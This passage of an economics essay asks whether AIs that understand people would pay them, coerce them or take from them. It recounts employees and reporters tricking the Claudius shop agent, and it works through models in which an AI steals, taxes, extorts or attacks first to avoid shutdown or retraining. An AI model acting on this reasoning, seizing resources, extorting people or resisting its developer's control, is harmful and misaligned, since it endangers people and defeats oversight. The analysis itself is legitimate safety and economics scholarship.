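Andon Labs also helped with Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and dealt with the employees directly. At first Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes for less than they had cost. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, it rarely had a loss-making week, and it became reliable with honest customers. It also found suppliers easily. Even in the first phase, when someone asked for a particular chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch specialities.

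Claudius was still easy to fool. When it held a vote on a name for the AI agent that Anthropic had appointed as its boss, one employee said that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence, and soon afterwards it announced that a human employee had become chief executive. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal got a version of the shop to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. Claudius could follow everything these people said, but it failed because it didn't check whether any of it was true.

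Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A new tool also let it collect payment before placing an order. An AI that knew much less about people could do both.

Luna also had trouble keeping track of employees. One worker at Andon Market arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Luna eventually issued warnings and recommended dismissal, but *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Employing this worker therefore took human time in addition to Luna's work.

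Grace suggested that ants might lack the memory to keep a commitment for five minutes, but in this case it was the employer that had the poor memory. Better record-keeping should solve that problem fairly soon, and cameras or automatic tests can make many kinds of work easier to check. These improvements come from watching people more closely, which a machine can do without having learned from human writing. An AI could skip the checks only if it could predict which workers would turn up and do the job properly, and the evidence on predicting individuals gives little reason to think it can.

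### Promises on both sides

Salib explains why even a simple sale needs some form of enforcement. A seller who has already been paid does best by delivering nothing, and a buyer who already has the goods does best by not paying. In his example, a cheat would gain five units of value without law. After a lawsuit, the cheat keeps only two, which is less than an honest deal would have brought. If both sides can foresee this, they keep their word and never go to court.

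Understanding people doesn't provide any of this. An AI may know that a customer is about to cheat and still have no remedy, because it can't own property or sue. So far, human owners have provided what AIs lack. Fortune reports that Luna's staff are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. They could therefore accept a job from an AI without relying on its word.

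Courts are of little use for small deals. Filan says he didn't try to get a stolen phone back because the attempt would have cost more than the phone. For a $25 job, people have to depend on reputation or on escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the work is done. RentAHuman offers escrow, but it does not protect everyone. One of the researchers applied for a job there, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application, and the researcher was not paid.

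That was a single attempt, but the site's records suggest a similar problem. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no record of anyone being hired. Mehta and Deshkumar think this fits a pattern in which posters collect the work and disappear, though a poster could also have closed a listing for an innocent reason. Applicants also can't easily find out who they are dealing with. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come through software.

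These are ordinary problems of trust, and they are worse for the party that understands less. An AI may be able to judge from a person's words and record whether they will keep a promise, while the person may have no way to tell whether the AI's promise is sincere. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that people who hope to bargain with an AI that does not share their values need both something to offer and enough understanding of the AI's mind to tell a real commitment from a false one.

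Learning from human writing could even make an AI's promises harder to trust. An AI that knows exactly what a sincere promise sounds like can produce one whether or not it intends to keep it, so people learn very little from its words. If they respond by demanding payment in advance, insisting on inspections or refusing to deal, transaction costs rise for honest and dishonest AIs alike. An honest AI would then have a reason to make itself easier to understand, for example by letting people examine how it reaches decisions. But people would need methods that the AI couldn't fool.

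People may also fail to notice when they are losing. In some rounds of Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale with a midpoint of 4. People who can't see that they are getting a poor deal will not demand safeguards. This keeps transaction costs low, but it doesn't show that they can trust the other side.

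Small deals can avoid much of the problem. If an AI pays for each day's sweeping at the end of the day, the sweeper never has more than a day's wages at risk. Larger promises are harder to split up. Salib says that a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because whoever broke it would leave no judges to hear the case. He relies instead on repeated everyday trade, which can work only while the AI expects to gain more from the next deal with people than from breaking the current one.

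## If dealing with people is cheap, is it worth an AI's while?

How much an AI would gain from its next deal with people depends on what they could do for it and how else it could get that work done. Even if AI becomes better than people at every task, it could still have reason to hire them. Economists have known this since David Ricardo published his analysis of trade between England and Portugal in 1817, but his argument rests on conditions that may not hold between people and AI.

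### Why a better worker may hire a worse one

In Salib's example, a tax lawyer named Alice would lose $1,000 in fees by doing her own taxes. Betty, the preparer she hires, gives up only the $300 or so that another client would have paid her. Betty is slower, but economists say she has a comparative advantage because she gives up less. Alice could be faster than Betty at every job in the office, but she couldn't have a comparative advantage in all of them, because an hour spent on one job can't be spent on another.

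In his AXRP interview, Salib imagines an AI that is better than people at everything and cares most about finding prime numbers. There is no largest prime, so it can always find more, but it has a limited number of chips. It could use a chip for sweeping its server racks, or hire a person to sweep and use the chip to look for primes. If the extra primes are worth more to it than the wage, it hires the person. A more capable AI would still do so, because each chip would find primes faster and the AI would give up more by using one for sweeping.

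Salib calls this a toy example, and uses it to argue that nobody can easily guess how capable AI would have to be before people were no longer worth hiring. He is right that being better at everything wouldn't be enough to make people not worth hiring. But his example allows only two ways to clean the racks, and an AI would have others. Sweeping doesn't take a chip good enough for number theory, so if a simple robot with a cheap chip can do it, the AI can save its best chips without hiring anyone. Alice could do much the same by buying a $50 program that did her taxes as well as Betty does. Betty would still give up less than Alice by doing taxes, but she would lose the work to the program.

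### When a machine is cheaper than a person

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would not trade with people, because he expects that some technology could always do the job with fewer resources than a person. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he compares trading with a superintelligence to selling an Oreo cookie for $77 to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of $170 billion. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

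Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that happy, healthy and free people are hardly ever the most efficient way to solve a problem. They point out that a person working with a chess program loses to a program playing alone, and that doctors who consult an AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI alone. These examples show that people can get in the way when they help with a task, but not that an AI should keep every task for itself. Alice would probably also work more slowly with Betty helping her, yet she gains by handing the whole job over to Betty.

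Yudkowsky and Soares have a more damaging reply to the suggestion that AI would value human advice because people would see things differently. They say a superintelligence could design many kinds of AI minds, which would differ from one another more than people do and use much less energy. People would get the work only if they used fewer resources than a substitute designed for the purpose.

### When understanding people changes the decision

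Four quantities determine whether an AI should hire a person. V is what the task is worth to the AI. U is the person's upkeep, meaning the resources that keep them alive and able to work, valued at what the AI could otherwise do with them. T is the transaction cost. S is the cost of a substitute, which might be a machine, a program or a simulation. If the AI has to cover the person's upkeep, then

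gain from hiring = V − U − T

gain from the substitute = V − S

The task is worth the same whoever does it, so the AI should hire the person only when

U + T < S

Suppose the task is worth 10, upkeep is 5, the transaction cost is 4 and a substitute costs 3. Hiring yields 1 and the substitute yields 7. If the AI comes to understand people so well that the transaction cost falls to 1, hiring yields 4, but the AI still chooses the substitute. If the substitute costs 7 instead, it yields only 3, and the same fall in the transaction cost leads the AI to switch from the substitute to hiring.

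| Cost of the substitute | Gain from the substitute | Gain from hiring, transaction cost 4 | Gain from hiring, transaction cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

With a substitute that costs 7, the AI would leave people out when dealing with them cost 4, but would hire a person once it cost 1. In general, understanding people changes the decision only when

U + new T < S < U + old T

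In this example, the AI's choice changes only if the substitute costs between 6 and 9. If it costs less than 6, the AI uses it either way, and if it costs more than 9, the AI hires the person either way. For a job that no substitute can do, the AI compares hiring with leaving the job undone, so V replaces S.

Grace's cafeteria ants fall within this range, since their sugar costs less than paying a person to sweep. When a substitute costs less than upkeep, trade offers no gain. If upkeep cost 5 and a substitute cost 3, an AI would choose the substitute even if dealing with people cost nothing.

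Training on human writing may also make substitutes cheaper. A model learns to talk to programmers and to write programs from the same text. Suppose such training cuts the transaction cost from 4 to 1, but also cuts the cost of the substitute from 7 to 5. Hiring then yields 4 and the substitute yields 5, so the person still doesn't get the job. This is most likely with work that people do in writing, because text is less help in building a machine for physical work such as crawling through an attic.

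### Who owns what people live on

A person's upkeep is a cost to the AI only if the AI could otherwise have used the resources. Suppose a woman feeds herself from her own farm and would sweep the racks for a payment of 1. The AI has no claim on her food, so it has to cover only the payment and the transaction cost. When the transaction cost is 4, hiring her yields 5, which is less than the 7 from the cheap substitute. If better understanding lowers the transaction cost to 1, hiring her yields 8, and she gets the job. The same improvement made no difference to someone whose upkeep the AI had to cover.

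Ricardo's theorem assumes something like the farm. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theorem compares trading with being left alone, so both sides must be able to refuse to trade and support themselves. Yudkowsky illustrates the theorem with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one of its 26 hours of work, and the other country five of its 50. The calculation assumes that the workers in both countries survive whatever happens, and it doesn't count the land that feeds them.

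Horses had no land of their own. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, their numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910. The remaining horses were still useful for something, or belonged to people who liked them. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, explains that feed had been getting cheaper, but stables took up city land and looking after horses took up people's time, and both had become more valuable for other purposes. A horse was no cheaper than a car for the many owners who had worked with horses all their lives and understood them very well.

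Many people own land, savings or shares, which protects them as long as an AI has to respect their ownership. If it didn't have to, it might prefer to take what they have. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which the energy a person uses to make one cat video would be enough for the AI to make 500.

Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight is an extreme version of this comparison. He is answering people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines a superintelligence that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its energy. Leaving a hole so that sunlight could reach Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the energy it collects. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. People could offer something in exchange for the light, but they would have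 to use the light to produce something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

This seems right for an AI that wants as much energy as it can get, doesn't care about people and doesn't have to respect their property. It is less clear how soon the problem would arise. An AI that used only a little of the Sun's output could expand without touching Earth's share. But Earth's energy and land might be the easiest for it to reach, since people would have built the AI here.

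The AI could also keep people alive with much less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of that sunlight. Growing their food takes far more energy, but still only a small part of the sunlight. An AI that wanted people's work could therefore greatly reduce the resources it used to support them, and would be more likely to hire them if it did. But their lives might be much worse than they are now.

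### Why the pay may be too low to live on

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular wage. When Filan objected that AIs might pay people less than they need to survive, Salib agreed that this was possible. He said that if far more people could do a job than an AI needed, they would bid the wage down to almost nothing.

An AI would pay at most the cost of the substitute minus the transaction cost for a task worth doing. If the substitute costs 3 and the transaction cost is 4, it wouldn't hire anyone even for free. If understanding people lowers the transaction cost to 1, it would pay up to 2. That creates a deal that benefits both sides, but someone who has to spend 5 on food and shelter can't live on 2. The farmer could accept the job because she already has food and shelter.

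The problem might not show up in employment figures. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates a market in which AI firms compete with firms staffed by people. In one run, all fourteen people kept their jobs after the AI firms arrived, but specialists' wages fell by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. People can remain worth hiring alongside more capable AI, but only if they accept wages that reflect their lower output and those wages are still better than their other options.

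The cost of a person's upkeep can also rise while their wages fall. Smith, who is optimistic about jobs, thinks the real danger is that AI will use up the land and energy that people need. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where farming businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He expects governments to step in before people starve, perhaps by limiting data centres or taxing their owners.

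### A model in which people and AI stop trading

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the more drastic conclusion that people and far stronger AIs would not trade at all. In its model, every agent spends fixed shares of its money in each period on its own products and on other agents' products. Each dollar brings the buyer a fixed benefit that depends on who the seller is. The total amount of money never changes, and every agent tries to get the highest average benefit in the long run.

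They begin with two agents. Agent A spends a share p of its money on B's products, and B spends a share q of its money on A's. After many rounds, A holds a share q/(p + q) of all the money. If A gets a benefit of a from each dollar it spends on itself and b from each dollar it spends on B, then

A's long-run benefit = q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)

Buying from B can make each of A's dollars more useful, but it leaves A with fewer dollars. Suppose B spends everything on A, so q is 1, and a is also 1. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1. If A spends everything on B, it has only half the money on average. A's benefit is then 0.75 when b is 1.5, which is worse than buying nothing, and A breaks even when b is 2. This is why Cai and colleagues find that the two agents will settle into trading only if each gets at least twice as much from a dollar spent on the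 other as from a dollar spent on itself.

They then consider two powerful AIs and two less capable humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. An AI buying from a human would do better to spend the money on itself, because it would get more for each dollar and keep more dollars. So the AIs don't buy from people. People don't buy from the AIs either, because the money would never come back to them, so they get no benefit from the AIs' products, however good those products are.

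The fixed benefit per dollar is the weakest part of this argument. In a real market, people who couldn't sell anything would cut their prices. Suppose a dollar buys an AI three units of sweeping from its own machine but only one from a person. If the person charges a quarter as much, a dollar buys four units, and the person gets the job. Comparative advantage depends on prices adjusting like this, so a model with fixed prices rules it out from the start. But the person now earns a quarter as much for the same work, so flexible prices may keep the AI trading with people without providing them a decent living.

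The model discourages trade in other ways too. All its products are the same, so people can't specialise in the things they are least bad at. Its agents care only about the long run, so a dying person wouldn't spend their savings on a cure from an AI. Cai and colleagues plan to add different products and buyers who care about the short term, and suggest studying what happens when the supply of money grows.

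The model is too optimistic in one respect. Everyone in it can always produce things for themselves, and nobody needs food or land that someone else might want. People who lose their AI customers carry on trading with each other as if the AIs didn't exist. Real people could do this only if they kept enough land and energy to live on.

### What could keep people worth hiring

Smith's main reason for optimism is that computing capacity will always be limited. In his example, a unit of capacity could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. It still makes sense for her to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly suggests that a superintelligence might leave routine production to people and save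 its processing power for designing tiny machines or for interstellar engineering.

How well this works depends on the price of computing. The AI appointment is worth $800 more than the human one, so the human doctor can compete only if she costs at least $800 less. She can charge up to $100 if a unit of capacity costs $900, but if it costs $300, patients would prefer the AI even if she worked for free. Smith doesn't expect the price to fall that far, because he thinks abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find uses for AI whose value keeps rising without limit.

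Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, comes to a less hopeful conclusion about wages. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing capacity keeps growing. People still earn something, because each hour they work frees some capacity for another use. For people who compete directly with AI, pay eventually settles at

wage = A × C

where A is the value of what a unit of computing capacity produces, and C is the capacity it would take to replace the person in the job that is hardest for AI to do. A neither falls to zero nor rises without limit, but settles at a constant. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow.

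In Restrepo's model, AI eventually has to do some of every essential job, although Ricardo's theorem might seem to suggest that it would specialise and leave some essential work to people. The amount of work people can do is roughly fixed, so if an economy relied on them for anything essential, the supply of that thing would stop growing while the supply of everything else kept growing.

Average wages in this model are still at least as high as before AI. Restrepo explains why in his slides for the paper. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a place without AI, where they would produce as much as people did before. If they had been earning less than that alongside AI, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they can't have been earning less. This argument assumes the workers would have something to work with there.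 Restrepo's model doesn't include land, and its workers don't need food. If AI's owners had already bought the farmland, the workers couldn't go back to farming it.

Growth could help people in other ways. Smith suggests that if average income reached $10 million a year, nobody would mind paying $300 for a haircut. He assumes that people own the AI, so they receive its profits and can spend them on one another. People could also live on what they own. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, someone whose share of it fell to a thousandth of its former size would still be ten times richer. Both benefits depend on ownership. An AI with no interest in people wouldn't pay them more just because it had become richer, unless it wanted something that only they could supply.

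People may keep doing some niche work for a long time, even if AI could do everything. Restrepo thinks economies can grow without expanding work such as crafts, hospitality or customer support, so automating that work may not be worth the computing capacity. Wages for such work would stay below the cost of automating it. *Organizing Intelligence* finds that human firms can survive in small markets even when AI takes over larger ones.

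Understanding people is likely to matter most for small or unusual jobs, because designing machines for such jobs is expensive. Suppose an AI needs someone to find a leak in an old building. A plumber wants $150, and a suitable robot would cost $200 to hire. The AI should use the robot if explaining the problem to the plumber and checking the work would cost another $100, but it should hire the plumber if it can do this for $20. As robots become cheaper and more versatile, fewer jobs will be like this.

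Salib's argument requires that neither side can foresee such opportunities running out soon, though they don't have to last forever. If an AI knew that trade with people would stop being profitable next year, it would have less to lose by turning on them now. People who expected the AI to do so might strike first, which would give it a reason to act even sooner.

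## Would an AI that understands people pay them, or take from them and steer them?

Even if an AI could profit by paying people for their work, it might profit more by getting the same work without paying. Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Some of her readers replied that people communicate quite well with dogs, horses and other animals, but mostly own them.

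### Animals that work for people

A dog can learn what its owner wants and expect a treat for doing it. One reader pointed out that however many millions Lassie's trainer earned, the dog got a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears. If a dog won't cooperate, people can breed dogs that will, which is roughly how they turned wolves into dogs. Beekeepers similarly use what they know about bees to breed them, calm them with smoke, move their hives, and take their honey, leaving cheap syrup in its place.

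Other readers defended Grace. One would happily give a dog many treats to stop eating deer droppings, because the habit can lead to expensive vet bills, but can't explain the offer to it. Another makes small bargains with a cat. These examples support Grace's claim that better communication would allow more trade. But the owner still decides where the animal lives, whether it breeds and when it dies. Many owners treat their pets far better than they need to because they love them. An AI that didn't care about people wouldn't have that reason to treat them well.

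People could hope for better terms from an AI than dogs get from people, because a dog can't understand a contract, save its wages or organise a strike. Human slavery is a closer comparison, because slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and knew that those people could understand an offer of wages. Slaveholders used force because the law let them and it got them the work more cheaply.

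Slavery also shows a gap in Grace's argument. She says force is a poor way to get value from ants, since killing a colony doesn't get the pipes cleaned. But force works badly on ants partly because nobody can threaten them. People understand threats, so an AI that can offer them wages can also threaten to punish them if they refuse to work. Even Grace's simplest deal with the ants is a threat, since it spares them only if they go elsewhere.

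### Knowing people in order to tax them

Governments have often worked hard to understand their people, and the political scientist James C. Scott explains why in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound. Early governments had only a vague idea of how many people they ruled, what those people owned or how much they harvested. Towns had their own weights and measures, and most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century. An official needed local help even to identify a person, and the locals could mislead him.

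Governments responded with surnames, censuses, land registers and standard measures. Scott calls this making society legible. In *Seeing Like a State*, quoted in *High Modernism and Expert Knowledge* (2010), he says it simplified "taxation, conscription, and prevention of rebellion".

People often resisted being recorded and taxed. In 1427 Florence tried to record the name, wealth, home, land and age of everyone it ruled. Scott says Tuscans had little doubt about the purpose, and the project failed largely because they stalled. When France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them, which damaged their health for generations.

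Being hard to understand didn't always protect people, though. Officials who didn't know what a village could afford sometimes demanded too much, and the villagers fled or revolted. A better-informed government could collect more in total without causing either. In a response to Scott, Donald Boudreaux argues that legibility also benefited people, because standardised information helped strangers do business over long distances. Scott's history suggests that the same knowledge can serve trade or taxation, and that much depends on whether people can refuse.

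People are less able to resist being understood by a language model, because it learns about people in general from text they have already written. They have more control over what it learns about them individually, since today's models still have to get most of that by asking or observing.

### Buying land and seizing it

Scott's governments already had power over the people they counted. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied a case in which both sides could bargain or fight. They asked why white settlers in North America sometimes bought land from Native Americans and sometimes seized it.

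Relations between settlers and Native Americans usually began fairly peacefully and then got worse, according to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The Independent Institute says that Native Americans had received some $800 million for their land by the twentieth century.

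Anderson and McChesney attribute the change mainly to fighting becoming easier for settlers and bargaining becoming harder. Early settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. A standing army took much of the burden of war off settlers. It also created officers whose careers depended on fighting. Reason dates this army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative puts the important change after the Civil War. Buying land also became harder as settlers moved west, because the Plains tribes followed the bison, which made it less clear who owned which land and harder for the tribes to enforce their claims.

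Much else changed in those decades, including the number of settlers, so counts of treaties and battles can't show how much the army mattered. But a failure of communication probably doesn't explain the change, because by 1860 the two sides had been talking, trading and signing treaties for much longer than they had in 1790.

The treaties also involved force. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. *Settler colonialism, coercion and activism* (2020) models the violence and coercion that came before negotiations. A sale can therefore look voluntary in the records even though the seller expected force if they refused.

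The economics of this choice can be put as a simple comparison. A party that cares only about its own gain will take something by force when

cost of force + value that force destroys < price + transaction cost

Suppose settlers want land priced at 10, and arranging the sale costs another 2. If fighting for the land costs 12 and ruins crops worth 3, they should buy, because 12 is less than 15. If an army reduces their cost of fighting to 5, seizing the land costs them only 8 in total, so they will seize it. Even if the two sides understood each other so well that arranging a sale cost nothing, buying would still cost 10. The price might also fall, as Wood found, because the owners know they could lose the land anyway.

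Force tends to destroy more of what the taker wants when the taker is after people's work rather than their land. Land is still there after its owners have gone, but people have to be alive and at least somewhat cooperative to work.

### Four situations in which an AI might hold back

Thompson uses this kind of reasoning to argue that even a superintelligence with no concern for people might not take everything they have. He imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips, and people who own the zinc. He considers four situations. The AI and the people rank their possible outcomes as follows.

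| Situation | The AI's outcomes, best first | People's outcomes, best first |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Steal unpunished; trade; steal and be punished | Trade; then either punish the theft or accept it, whichever costs less |
| People can flee to a rival AI | Steal everything; skim; take what is left after people flee; trade | Trade; lose a little to skimming; flee; resist skimming in vain; stay and lose everything |
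| People can't flee | Steal everything; tax; take what is left in later years; trade | Trade; pay the tax; lose everything |
| The AI has one chance to take | Steal a surplus; trade; ignore people; steal from people who have almost nothing | Trade; keep a surplus in peace; live in peace with just enough; lose a little; lose everything |

In the first situation, people can fine the AI, cut its electricity or limit its computing power. The threat works only if punishing a theft would cost them less than accepting it. If recovering $50 worth of zinc would cost $200, the AI can expect to get away with stealing it. If recovering it would cost $20, the AI is better off buying it.

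In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs are just as strong. People can move part of their production into a rival's territory, where they will lose less. If the local AI steals everything, it gets a lot once and little afterwards. If it skims a modest amount each year, people stay and it can keep doing so.

Its choice depends on its patience. Let δ be the value the AI puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now, so that δ is close to 1 for a very patient AI and close to 0 for a very impatient one. It prefers to skim when

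skim / (1 − δ) ≥ steal + δ × leftovers / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of skimming every year, and the right side is the value of stealing everything now and taking the leftovers from then on. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (steal − skim) / (steal − leftovers)

For example, if stealing brings in 10, skimming 6 and the leftovers 2, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 4/8, or 0.5.

In the third situation, a single AI rules and nobody can flee. It still has a reason to limit what it takes, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. The economist Mancur Olson used this argument to explain why a settled dictator may take less than a passing bandit. Thompson's AI taxes people if it is patient, the same condition that made it skim. He expects it to be patient, since software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that training AIs to care only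 about the short term could backfire.

The argument requires that whoever takes also suffers the later loss. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein describe a case where the taker didn't. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants and used them to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, which hurt the whole country, but the Inquisition kept what it had seized.

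Thompson's fourth situation removes the future as well. The AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because other AIs will soon take its place. If people have produced a surplus, it steals the surplus. If they produce only enough to live on, robbing them isn't worth the effort, so the AI must either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. It pays when

δ ≥ value of ignoring people / value of trade

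where δ now compares the time of delivery with the time of payment. If trade is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it pays as long as δ is at least 0.75. Thompson bases this on research by the economist Peter Leeson into people in west central Africa who traded with bandits by getting them to pay first.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is impatient. But in his second and third situations, the AI never pays anyone. He allows that the patient monopolist might be a slave-owner, who would provide food, healthcare and education whenever these raised output. So his model does more to show why people might survive than why they would be paid.

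His list also leaves out substitutes for people. In the third situation, he assumes that taxing people brings in more each year than the AI could get after ruining them. Suppose the AI could make 8 a year by putting its own machines on their land, while taxing them brings in only 6. The required δ would then be (10 − 6)/(10 − 8), or 2, but δ can't exceed 1, so even the most patient AI would take the land. Thompson thinks people would keep a comparative advantage in routine work, so his conclusion depends on their remaining worth the resources they use.

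### If the AI can predict what people will do

Thompson doesn't consider what happens to these protections when the AI understands people very well. The analysis below extends his four situations to an AI that can tell when people will flee, how much they are hiding and whether their threats are serious.

The AI will see whether people are bluffing when they threaten to punish theft, and will buy the zinc if they aren't. It could also choose thefts that nobody would find worth punishing, such as taking $5 from each of a million people. People could protect themselves by setting up an agency that punishes small thefts automatically, which would make the threat real.

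Suppose everyone in an AI's territory earns $100 a week, and each person will leave if the AI takes more than a certain amount. These limits are spread evenly between $20 and $60. If the AI knows only this spread and has to take the same amount from everyone, it collects the most by taking $30. A quarter of the people leave, and it collects an average of $22.50 per original resident. If it knows each person's limit, it can take exactly that much, so it collects $40 on average and nobody leaves.

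The first AI only needs to predict a group, which today's models do fairly well. They are bad at predicting individuals, which the second AI has to do. People therefore benefit from being hard to predict individually, because an AI that isn't sure of the least each person would accept to stay has to leave most of them with more than that.

Something similar applies to people who hide part of their output from a monopolist. If the AI can estimate how much each person can produce, it can demand a fixed amount based on that estimate. People would keep anything above that amount, so they would still have a reason to work hard, but the AI could set it high enough to leave them very little.

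Better prediction could also make people safer in one respect, because an AI that can skim more without driving people away has less reason to steal everything. In the earlier example, if prediction raises the amount the AI can skim each year from 6 to 8, the patience required falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Even a less patient AI would then spare people, although it would leave them less each year. But if prediction instead helps the AI track down those who flee, raising the leftovers from 2 to 5, the patience required rises to 0.8.

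Threatening to withhold production works only if people can hold out. The threat is serious if they would rather grow just enough food than grow more and lose it. But they might want to store food for the winter, or some might give in before others. An AI that foresaw this could wait. It could also work out the smallest advance payment each person would accept. Trade would continue, but nearly all the gains would go to the AI.

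In every situation, an AI's ability to predict people weakens protections that depend on its uncertainty. It has much less effect on protections that depend on what people can do, such as cutting off electricity or moving beyond the AI's reach.

### Turning conflict into repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein want to give people and AIs more to lose from a fight. They focus on AIs of roughly human ability, which are strong enough to do great harm but could still lose to people. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer can switch it off or retrain it if their goals differ. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to shut it down sooner. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs to illustrate the problem.

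| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

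Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a vaccine formula for computing time, and courts could enforce the deal. Suppose, for illustration, that each deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. The two sides can keep making deals as long as neither attacks, and after 1,667 deals each has gained more than 5,000.

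This calculation values a deal in the distant future the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that if the parties cared less about the future, they would generally just need more deals. But if they value each deal at a fixed fraction δ of the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ). To reach 5,000, δ must be at least 0.9994. With one deal a day, they must value a gain a year from now at no less than about 80% of the same gain today. This condition would be much easier to meet with thousands of deals a day, and much harder for an AI that expected its developer to replace it within months.

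Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a fight neither side wants. If the AI is about to attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. So each side will keep the peace only if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would show AIs that people intend to cooperate. An AI that understood people well could tell whether they meant it. That would help if they did, but if the AI correctly predicted that they would take its rights away next year, it would have a reason to attack now.

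How much a war would destroy also matters. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. But if an AI had a 95% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 5%, it could expect about 90% from fighting, and people could avoid war only by letting it have at least that much.

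Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if an AI could win easily and with few losses, or if people had nothing left to offer. An AI short of energy might see people mainly as competitors for it. But Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could fight with almost no losses, since people facing defeat could destroy the resources it wanted.

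In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) defends similar rights. He argues that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would do better to buy them than to steal them and risk being shut down, as long as its abilities were close to human. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that such an AI would still look for profitable ways to break the rules. For example, the gain from secretly releasing a disease might outweigh the risk of getting caught.

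Byrnes also points out that a negotiated alternative to violence can be extortion. If an AI demands money in return for not releasing a disease, both sides may prefer the deal to the disease, and the AI can demand more later. He adds that AIs might all gain by agreeing to take everything people own and divide it among themselves. Assadi expects the opposite, because robbing one group of owners would make the others feel less secure. But the others might still feel secure if the AIs could reliably promise to rob only people.

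### Can persuasion replace payment?

An AI might also get what it wants by persuading people, without paying or threatening them. Language models have recently become very good at this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models could match human persuaders. Six months later, another study found that models were more persuasive than humans.

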